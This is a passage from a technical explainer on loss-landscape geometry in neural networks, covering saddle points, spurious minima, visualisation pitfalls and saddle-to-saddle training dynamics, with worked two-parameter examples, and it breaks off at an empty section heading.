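# Loss landscape geometry of neural networks, and what a single loss value leaves out about training

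## The loss, the parameters and the surface they define

The loss landscape of a neural network is the function that maps every possible setting of the network's parameters to a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of data. Researchers usually picture the landscape as a surface, with the parameters as positions on the ground and the loss as the height above them, and training as a walk downhill from a random starting point. The shape of the surface matters because the walk isn't guaranteed to reach a low loss. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes minimizing the loss as hard in theory but sometimes easy in practice. However, people mostly report only the height during a training run, as a loss curve that plots the loss against training time.

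The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training can change, mostly the weights by which one layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before. ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, has 855,770 parameters in the version that *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) examines, and large language models have billions. The loss surface lies over a space with one dimension for each parameter, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from having so many dimensions.

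### From errors to an average

A loss function scores the network on one example at a time. When the network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, the usual loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between prediction and target, often halved to simplify the derivative. When the network chooses among alternatives, it assigns each a probability, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of ½, and 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100. Language models train on cross-entropy, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text as the right answer.

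The loss is the average of these scores:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the full list of parameters, ℓ is the score on a single example with input xᵢ and target yᵢ, and m is the number of examples. The training loss averages ℓ over the data the network learns from, and the test loss averages it over data held out from training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the population loss as the average over the true distribution from which the data come. Nobody can compute that average for natural text, so the test loss serves as an estimate. Each kind of loss has its own surface over the same parameters, and a parameter setting that is low on one surface can be high on another.

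One could minimise the loss on the worst example instead of the average loss, as some older learning methods do. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, list three reasons why deep learning prefers the average: algorithms that process a few examples at a time can minimise it conveniently, a single outlier cannot dominate it, and many people think that pushing the training loss very low brings no benefit on new data. They dispute the last reason, and prove that in some situations better accuracy on the training set is crucial for performance on unseen examples. These reasons support optimising the average, but they don't show that it describes a finished model well.

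### Slopes and curvature

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter grows and the others stay put. Together they point in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent takes a small step the other way and repeats:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, so each step takes little compute but is somewhat inaccurate. Li and colleagues used batches of 128 images in most of their training runs.

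A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, whether the point is the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill, or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The slopes cannot tell these cases apart, since all of them are zero. For that one needs second derivatives. The Hessian is the square table of all of them, with the entry in row i and column j giving the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the matching eigenvalues κᵢ give the curvature along each. Close to a critical point θ*, the loss is approximately

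L(θ* + Δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ Σᵢ κᵢΔᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface curves upward in that direction and a negative one that it curves downward. A zero leaves the matter open: the loss might be perfectly flat there, or it might rise with, say, the fourth power of the distance.

The full Hessian of ResNet-56 would have about 730 billion entries, so researchers avoid writing it out. They compute its product with chosen vectors. Each product takes little more than two gradient computations, and these products are enough to find the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

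### A network with two parameters

All of this fits on a sheet of paper if the network is small enough. Take a network that multiplies its input x by one weight and the result by another, so that its output is y = abx, and give it the task of copying its input, so that the target is y = x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the average of the halved squared errors is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

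Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) open *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* with this same function, in different notation, as the simplest possible case of a two-layer network. As a function of its input, the network is a straight line through the origin, and replacing ab with a single weight c would give the loss ½(c − 1)², a parabola with one lowest point. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) pointed out in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* that linear networks of any depth are linear in their input but non-linear in their parameters. Splitting one weight into two therefore gives the loss surface a quite different shape, even though the network can still compute exactly the same set of functions.

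The slopes are (ab − 1)b along a and (ab − 1)a along b. Both are zero only at the origin and on the curve ab = 1. At the origin, the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is ½. Moving from there to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss to 0.490, and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to 0.510, so the origin is a saddle point. It is a strict saddle, meaning that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. The curve ab = 1 is a hyperbola with two branches, and the loss is zero at every point on it.

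| a | b | ab | Loss | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | y = 2x |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | y = 0.5x |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | y = 1.5x |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | y = x |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | y = x |

At (0.5, 1) the slopes are −0.5 and −0.25, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.55, 1.025). The product ab is then about 0.564, and the loss has dropped from 0.125 to 0.095. Each weight moves in proportion to the other. Lejay and colleagues derive from this that, in the limit of very small steps, the difference a² − b² stays constant during training. The starting point therefore determines which perfect solution training reaches. From (0.5, 1) the path ends near (0.83, 1.20), and from any point with a = b > 0 it ends at (1, 1). The final loss is zero in both cases, so nobody could infer the starting point from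 it.

### How one number loses information

Two networks in the table have a loss of 0.125 but compute different functions, since one halves its input and the other multiplies it by 1.5. Infinitely many parameter settings have a loss of zero, although they all compute the same function. So even with two parameters, the loss does not determine the parameters, and away from its minimum it does not determine the function either.

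Larger networks have far more of this freedom. In a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output the same. So does swapping two hidden units together with their connections. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, conclude from work on such symmetries that the best solutions of a network with many spare parameters typically form connected sheets rather than isolated points. The freedom to change parameters in some directions with little or no change in the loss is called degeneracy. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use it to argue that counting parameters overstates how many a network effectively has.

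These symmetries are harmless because the networks they relate compute the same function. Equal loss on a finite training set is a much weaker condition than that. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) note in the literature review of *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that networks can reach zero training loss on classification problems even when the labels are completely random. A network can therefore reach zero training loss without learning anything that carries over to new data.

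Averaging over examples also discards information. A model that gives the right answer a probability of ½ on every example has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Another model might be certain of the right answer on half of the examples and give it a probability of ¼ on the rest. Its losses on the two halves are 0 and 1.39, which also average 0.69.

The overall loss can also hide opposing changes during training. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and tracked the loss on each training image. They found groups of images whose losses swung in opposite directions by growing amounts. The overall training loss at first showed little of this because the groups were a small fraction of the data. For example, most images with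 a blue sky show aeroplanes, but some show other things. A training step that makes the network more likely to answer "plane" when it detects sky lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images with sky, and the next step can undo this.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) make the more general claim that smooth loss curves conceal many sudden improvements, which occur at different times and affect different examples or depend on movement in different directions of parameter space. This is possible because the sum of many abrupt drops can decline smoothly if they happen at different times. Whether real training runs consist of such drops is an empirical question.

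Two questions about any loss value are how much models that share it can differ and how much a model can change internally while its loss curve stays smooth.

### Why pictures of the surface mislead

Nobody can draw a loss surface in a million dimensions, so researchers choose a line or a plane through parameter space and plot the loss along it. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe did this for the straight line from a network's random starting point to its trained solution and found no local minima. That may not be evidence that training is easy, because *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) raises the possibility that the result is close to trivial. An untrained network performs so badly that the loss may fall along almost any line from it to a solution.

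Li and colleagues instead plotted the loss as a relief map over a plane, centred on a trained solution and spanned by two random directions. Their images of ResNet-56 show a smooth bowl when the network has skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer) and a jagged surface when it does not. They also showed that such plots can easily mislead. In one test, the solution from small-batch training lay in a wider valley than the one from large-batch training. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the widths reversed, although the small-batch network did better on test data both times. The plots had mostly measured the size of the weights, because a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones.

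Filter normalisation rescales each part of the random direction to match the size of the corresponding group of weights in the network. In the experiments that introduced it, the apparent width of the valleys tracked test error once this rescaling was applied. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the plotted values still explode for some networks, because the method controls the size of the changes to the weights but not their effect on the layers' outputs.

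Rescaling also cannot recover what a random plane leaves out. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions are almost perpendicular. The expected size of the cosine between them is about √(2/(πn)), which for ResNet-56 is less than 0.001. A training path projected onto a random plane therefore shrinks to almost nothing. Li and colleagues got usable pictures of training paths only by choosing the two directions that captured the most movement, which accounted for between 40% and 90% of it.

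Random planar slices can also hide saddles. Böttcher and Wheeler built a test function whose critical point has 1,000 directions of upward curvature and several hundred of downward curvature, and cut 10,000 random planes through it. About 0.5% of the planes showed a saddle. The curvature in a random slice is, on average, proportional to the mean of all the curvatures, so a modest majority of upward directions is enough to make the point look like a minimum in most slices. Li and colleagues had already warned that a convex-looking plot means only that positive curvature dominates. Böttcher and Wheeler dispute Li and colleagues' formula for exactly how the curvatures combine in a plot, but the warning still holds.

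They disagree more seriously about how much the pictures miss. Li and colleagues computed extreme eigenvalues across their plots and judged that the bowls hid no major downward curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler trained DenseNet-121, another image classifier, and found eigenvalues from −109.1 to 1,937.5 at the end point. Random slices showed a minimum. When they moved along the direction of negative curvature instead, the training loss fell to less than a tenth of its value at the supposed minimum. (The test loss at that lower point was large, so it was no better as a model.)

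Flat directions are even harder to detect. A random direction contains a little of every eigenvector, and the steep ones dominate the change in loss. Hoogland and colleagues therefore regard random slices as biased against degeneracy, which is what they want to measure. In the two-parameter network, a step from the solution (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the loss to 0.022, while a step of the same length to (1.1, 0.9) raises it to only 0.00005, and (1.1, 1/1.1) is another perfect solution. Only one straight line through (1, 1) runs along the valley floor. A plot along almost any other line shows a single lowest point, even though the floor is an entire curve.

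## Saddle points and local minima

The loss of the two-parameter network has a slope of zero at the origin and along the curve ab = 1, but only the curve contains solutions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian distinguish the origin from the curve. If all of them are positive at a critical point, where the slope is zero, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum, meaning no nearby setting has a lower loss. If all of them are negative, the point is a local maximum, and if some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point. A zero eigenvalue can leave the type undecided. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) calls critical points with a zero eigenvalue degenerate.

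For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian is

H(a, b) = [[b², 2ab − 1], [2ab − 1, a²]]

At the origin, the Hessian is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], with eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1). The negative eigenvalue makes the origin a strict saddle. At the solution (1, 1), the Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley floor. The point is a minimum because the loss is zero there and cannot be negative.

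A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum, which is the lowest loss the network can reach. The two-parameter network has no spurious minima, but researchers traditionally worried about them in larger networks. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) describes how the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s earned a reputation for unreliable training, which helped push researchers towards methods with convex losses. People who trained larger networks later noticed that repeated runs gave very similar results.

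### Why bad minima might be rare

One explanation for the success of training is that, in many dimensions, nearly all critical points with a high loss are saddles. This explanation works only if the losses of neural networks resemble the functions for which the claim is true, and if gradient descent gets past the saddles in a reasonable time.

The argument that saddle points outnumber local minima in high dimensions comes from statistical physics. At a local minimum with no flat directions, all n eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If each sign were an independent coin flip, this would happen with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten parameters and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Actual eigenvalues aren't independent, and their signs depend on the loss at that point. Dauphin and colleagues rely on a 2007 result by Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions, a standard model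 of random surfaces. The eigenvalues at a critical point of such a function follow a semicircular distribution, which shifts towards negative values as the loss rises. At the global minimum, the whole distribution lies above zero. A critical point with a much higher loss almost certainly has some downward directions, so the local minima have losses close to the lowest one.

A network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for networks. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with the images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They then searched for critical points of any kind near points along the training paths and, for MNIST, near random weights as well. Critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle exactly,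 and many clustered at zero. The result supports the analogy for networks of this size, but a search from these starting points may not find a representative sample of all critical points.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the analogy instead of only testing it. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the input multiplied by the weights along the way, and inactive units switch some paths off. For a network with H layers of weights, they simplify the loss until, apart from constants, it becomes

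L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where the sum runs over all sequences of H weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights and the X's are independent random numbers. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. When Λ is large, critical points above the level −2Λ√((H−1)/H) almost certainly have a very large number of downward directions. Below that level lies a band with a layered structure. Its lowest layer contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles with one downward direction, and so on. Finding the global minimum takes exponentially long, but every minimum in the band is nearly as low.

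The derivation relies on strong assumptions. It treats the inputs on different paths as independent, even though one input feeds many paths, and it gives every path the same chance of being active regardless of the input. It also spreads the distinct weights evenly over the network and confines them to a sphere. Choromanska and colleagues call their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Huang and Deng still describe the main ones as unverified for practical architectures. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, dropped the restriction to ReLUs and found both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass model. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and uses spin glasses as a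 tractable setting for studying gradient descent in high dimensions.

Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken MNIST images. The test losses varied less from run to run as the networks grew, even after rescaling. The solutions they checked were minima or saddles with only around 1% negative eigenvalues. However, these networks had a single hidden layer, which corresponds to H = 2, where the spin-glass energy is a quadratic function on a sphere with just two local minima, both global. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the layered band. The correlation between training loss and test loss across runs fell from 0.76 for the smallest networks to 0.41 for the largest, so a solution's exact training loss became a poorer guide to its quality.

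### What holds for linear networks

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, for linear networks with one hidden layer and under some conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared loss is global. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks, and Kawaguchi proved a version for any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof by matching each local minimum of a deep linear network to a local minimum of a shallow one. In the two-parameter network, for example, the loss is a parabola as a function of the product ab, so a nearby product always gives a lower loss unless ab is already 1. Small changes in the weights can change the product to first order everywhere except at the origin, which is a saddle point.

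Critics often object that these results assume squared loss, whereas most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result, under some further conditions, to every convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, so Huang and Deng's claim that it does not extend to cross-entropy seems too strong. The larger limitation is that the networks are linear, so their lack of spurious minima proves nothing about networks that can compute more than linear functions.

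Lejay and colleagues (2026) go beyond the critical points to the terrain between them. They multiply all the weight matrices of a linear network into a single matrix Z and define a set called the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line of lowest points along a valley. Z belongs to it if no extra linear transformation of the inputs, placed in front of the network, would lower the loss. Every critical point lies on this set. Each one amounts to a choice of output directions that the network fits as well as possible while it ignores the rest, and the loss there is

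½(total − sum of the eigenvalues of the chosen directions)

where the total is the sum of the squared targets and each eigenvalue measures how much of it the inputs can explain along one direction. The two-parameter network has one direction with eigenvalue 1. Ignoring it gives a loss of ½, at the origin, and fitting it gives 0.

Suppose instead that there are three directions, with eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, and that the network can fit only two of them because its narrowest layer has two units. Fitting those with eigenvalues 3 and 1 gives a critical point with a loss of 3. Lejay and colleagues construct a path out of it by rotating the weakest chosen direction towards the strongest one. After a rotation by an angle θ, the loss is 3 − 2.5 sin²θ, which falls steadily to 0.5, the global minimum for this network. They use such paths to prove that every critical point is either a global minimum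 or a saddle from which a downhill path leads to a global minimum. The proof requires only that the columns of the input data be linearly independent, a weaker condition than earlier work required. In their numerical experiments, gradient descent quickly entered the thalweg and bypassed the saddles on it.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Non-linear networks can have spurious minima even when a perfect solution exists. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU units, with Gaussian inputs and squared loss. The targets came from a teacher network of the same form and size, whose weight vectors were perpendicular and had length one. They gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training ended in these minima quite often,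 and more often in larger networks, which contradicts the idea that growth alone removes bad minima. However, the minima became far less common when the trained network had slightly more units than the teacher.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) describe minima in the same setting exactly in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They replace the weights with two sets of overlaps (scalar products of weight vectors), one among the student's units and one between the student's units and the teacher's. The population loss depends only on these overlaps, so its critical points satisfy a small set of equations that don't change with the number of inputs. The solutions fall into families according to how many student units point against a teacher unit. The remaining units compensate for the error, which cancels the slope that would otherwise turn the opposing units around.

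The table gives the share of 10,000 random starts that reached each family when the teacher had 17 units.

| Student units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

In a second table in the same paper, which compares training methods, ordinary gradient descent with 19 units has a success rate of only 77.50%. The two figures conflict, though both are much higher than the rate for 17 units. Each family has its own loss value, so in this setting the final loss is enough to tell how many units point the wrong way, but not which ones.

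*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) had already proved that adding one or two units turns certain symmetric spurious minima into saddles. Huang and colleagues observed the same effect by making small random changes to the weights at spurious minima and continuing training. With 17 units the network returned to the same minimum, but with an extra unit it escaped. Once the student network had 18 units, they found no stable minima with one wrong unit. Families with two or more wrong units survived in a new form that was more than the old minima with an idle unit added. Extra width therefore makes the global minimum much easier to reach but does not remove every spurious minimum. These results concern an artificial task with unlimited data, where the number of units needed is known exactly.

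Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, explain how extra width can create a way out of a critical point when the activation function is smooth, which ReLU is not. If we start at a critical point of a narrow network, replace one hidden unit with two copies, and split its output weight v into λv and (1 − λ)v, the network computes the same function for every λ. All these settings are critical points of the wider network, and together they form a stationary plateau. The plateau is a straight line for two copies and has more dimensions for more copies.

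Whether a point on the plateau is a minimum depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Shift the incoming weights of one copy by δ/λ and those of the other by −δ/(1 − λ). The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

δᵀMδ / (2λ(1 − λ))

where M, which Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian, combines the network's current errors with the curvature of the unit's activation function. Suppose that the original point was a local minimum with a loss above zero. If all of M's eigenvalues are positive, the wider network has a local minimum when λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a saddle otherwise. If they are all negative, the minima lie outside that range instead. If M has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the plateau is a saddle. For example, a unit with output weight 2 and a positive M can split into 1.5 and 0.5 and leave the network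 trapped, while a split into 3 and −1 gives it a way down. Splitting a unit at a saddle only ever produces saddles.

### Getting away from a saddle

The curvature determines how quickly gradient descent leaves a saddle. Near a critical point, each step multiplies the distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηκ, where κ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. At the origin of the two-parameter network, with η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance along (1, 1) by 1.1 and the distance along (1, −1) by 0.9. Starting from (0.001, 0.001), gradient descent takes 49 steps to reach (0.1, 0.1), while the loss falls only from 0.499999 to 0.490. Starting from (0.000001, 0.000001), it takes 121 steps.

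If the weights instead start exactly on the line a = −b, the two slopes move them straight towards the origin, and gradient descent converges to the saddle if the start is close enough. But a line has no area, so a random start has probability zero of landing on it. Lee and colleagues proved more generally in 2016 that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle.

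Their theorem puts no limit on how long gradient descent takes to escape a saddle. In 2017, Du and colleagues constructed functions on which gradient descent passes a series of saddles and needs exponentially many steps in total. While the parameters are near one saddle, they drift closer to the path that leads straight into the next, so each delay is longer than the one before by a constant factor. Jin and colleagues showed in the same year that gradient descent with small random perturbations avoids this slowdown. It gets past strict saddles and approaches a local minimum in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters.

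The noise in SGD doesn't always have the same effect as an independent random nudge to the weights. In the two-parameter network, the gradient for a single example with input x is (ab − 1)x² times (b, a). On the line a = −b, this gradient points along the line for every example, so random batches never push the weights off it, but an independent nudge does.

Deeper networks also have saddles that are not strict. With three weights, y = abc·x and the loss is ½(abc − 1)². At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but the loss still falls towards (1, 1, 1). Huang and Deng say such saddles occur in networks deeper than three layers. They must be counting the input layer, since three layers of weights are enough. The guarantees for strict saddles don't apply here. With η = 0.1 again, gradient descent takes about 9,900 steps to raise all the weights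 from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 49 in the two-weight network.

Methods that use curvature can do better or worse than gradient descent. Newton's method divides the slope along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, which reverses the step wherever the curvature is negative. It moves the two-parameter network from (0.1, 0.1) to about (−0.002, −0.002), almost onto the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues used this attraction to find critical points. For training, they proposed dividing by the absolute value of the eigenvalue instead, which would move the weights from the same point to about (0.2, 0.2).

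On a network with seven hidden layers that compresses and reconstructs MNIST digits, SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. Switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69, so SGD had not reached the bottom of a valley. This doesn't prove that a saddle caused the stall, because the method also speeds up progress along gently sloping valley floors with no negative curvature. Better evidence for a saddle comes from a small recurrent network trained to predict text, where the Hessian had fewer negative eigenvalues at the solution found after the switch than at the point where SGD stalled. In both networks, the flat loss curve wrongly suggested that training had finished.

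## Plateaus and drops: training that moves from saddle to saddle

After a network's parameters leave one saddle point, they may approach another. The loss curve then alternates between plateaus, where the parameters stay near a saddle, and steep drops, where they move to the next one. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It appears even in linear networks with a single hidden layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived formulas for the full course of training in such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

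### Three components and three drops

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Everything a linear network can learn is then contained in the correlations between inputs and targets. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into components. Each component links one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. For example, a network with three inputs and the targets 4x₁, 2x₂ and x₃ has three components, with singular values 4, 2 and 1.

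Suppose that each hidden unit starts out serving only one component. The components then never interfere with each other, and each behaves like the two-parameter network with sx as the target instead of x. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let u = ab be the strength with which the network has learned the component. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights start balanced, with a = b, they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u and

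du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at the start because u is small, and slow at the end because the error s − u is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Here u₀ is the strength at the start. The curve reaches half its final height at

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The loss is ½Σ(s − u)², so learning a component of size s lowers it by about s²/2. In the example, the loss starts near 10.5.

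| Component size s | Half-time if u₀ = 0.001 | Half-time if u₀ = 10⁻⁹ | Time from 10% to 90% of final strength | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 5.35 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 10.36 | 2.20 | 0.5 |

Smaller initial weights delay each component's rise but don't change how long it takes, which is ln(81)/(2s) from 10% to 90%. The size of the initial weights therefore affects whether the plateaus are visible. With u₀ = 0.001, the component of size 4 reaches 90% at t = 1.31, and the component of size 2 reaches 10% just afterward, at t = 1.35. The loss curve bends between the two drops but never becomes flat. With u₀ = 10⁻⁹, those two moments are about 1.8 apart, and the curve has a clear plateau at a loss of 2.5. In a task with many components of similar size, the sigmoids could overlap so much that the loss curve looks smooth.

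The loss also reflects little of what happens during a plateau. With u₀ = 0.001, the strength of the largest component grows 54-fold in the first half unit of time, while the loss falls by only 2%.

### The saddle at each plateau

When the network has learned the component of size 4 and the other weights are still near zero, each remaining component is close to the origin of its own two-parameter network. The Hessian at that origin has eigenvalues s and −s, where s is the component's size, so the whole network is near a strict saddle. The height of the plateau follows from Lejay and colleagues' formula for the loss at a critical point. The eigenvalues in that formula are the squares of the component sizes, 16, 4 and 1, which sum to 21. Subtracting the 16 for the learned component and halving the result gives a loss of 2.5.

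Near the saddle, the weights a and b grow like e^(st), so u grows like e^(2st). All the components grow from the beginning, but at very different rates. By the time the component of size 4 has grown 10,000-fold, the component of size 2 has grown 100-fold and the component of size 1 only tenfold, so the network learns larger components first if all start with similar strengths. There is a critical point for each of the eight combinations of learned and unlearned components, but training from equal small strengths passes near only four of them. For example, it misses the saddle where the network has learned only the smallest component, which has a loss of 10.

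The plateaus come from the hidden layer. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare these equations with those of a linear model with one weight per component and no hidden layer. Each weight starts at zero and follows s(1 − e^(−t)), so every component in the example is halfway to its final value at t = 0.69. This model's loss falls exponentially from the first step.

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for specially chosen starting weights, then tested the solutions on networks with ordinary starting weights. They trained these networks on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree. The sigmoid curves approximated learning reasonably well in a linear network with small random starting weights and in a non-linear tanh network, though the researchers warned that the second match probably depends on the problem. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a 2019 follow-up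 by Saxe and colleagues used deep linear networks to reproduce patterns in how infants learn concepts, such as gradually dividing broad categories into finer ones.

With D layers of weights instead of two, the equation for a balanced component becomes

du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

For three layers the power of u is 4/3, so growth from a small start is much slower. The wait is proportional to 1/a₀, where a₀ is the initial weight, rather than to the logarithm of 1/a₀. This is why the three-weight network needed 9,900 steps to leave its saddle.

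In 2021, Jacot and colleagues conjectured that fully connected linear networks of any depth follow the same pattern if their random initial weights are small enough. Training would visit a series of saddles, and the rank of the network's overall matrix (the number of components it contains) would rise along the way. They proved this only for the path from the first saddle to the second.

### Simplicity bias in non-linear networks

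Many networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose that this happens because training moves from saddle to saddle. They measure a function's complexity by the number of units a network needs to compute it. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between tokens). In linear networks, this number is the rank of the linear map the network computes.

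They begin with two facts that hold for networks of any depth. First, every critical point of a narrow network reappears in wider ones, for instance when the extra unit has zero weights or, in a ReLU network, weights proportional to those of an existing unit. Splitting a unit into exact copies, as Ding and colleagues did, also produces critical points, but Zhang and colleagues find that the saddles training visits come from the other constructions. Second, training preserves such arrangements. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. The parameter settings with this property form an invariant manifold, meaning that training that starts there never leaves. A suitable small push can move a network from a saddle with h effective units onto a manifold with h + 1, where it eventually reaches the next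 saddle.

These facts show that paths from saddle to saddle exist, but not that training follows them. Zhang and colleagues study how training moves in two-layer networks with small initial weights. Using partly heuristic arguments, they find two mechanisms. If the output is linear in a unit's incoming weights, the weights grow fastest along the largest component of the data, and all the units line up with it. If the output is quadratic in those weights, as in linear self-attention (a simplified form of attention), the weights of the unit that started with the largest ones grow faster than those of the other units.

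The equation dv/dt = v² shows how a small lead becomes a large one. Its solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting value. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has only reached 0.0099. Exponential growth would have kept the ratio at two to one.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations of small models agree. Extra heads shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them, while extra hidden units make little difference in linear networks. Giving all the components the same size removes every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention.

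The saddle-to-saddle account does not cover every network. Zhang and colleagues think that two-layer tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Their weights line up early in training because tanh is almost linear near zero, but this does not confine them to an invariant manifold. The tanh network that matched the sigmoid curves of Saxe and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about tanh networks on other tasks. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture about which mechanism applies in each layer.

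Simplicity bias also has explanations that do not involve saddles. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes 2018 work by Valle-Perez and colleagues, who estimated how likely random parameters that fit the training data perfectly are to give a particular function. Their estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function. In another theory, which covers infinitely wide networks, a similarity measure between inputs is fixed at the start of training and determines which functions are easy to learn. So learning simple functions first doesn't show that a network passed any saddles.

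### The first escape in deep networks

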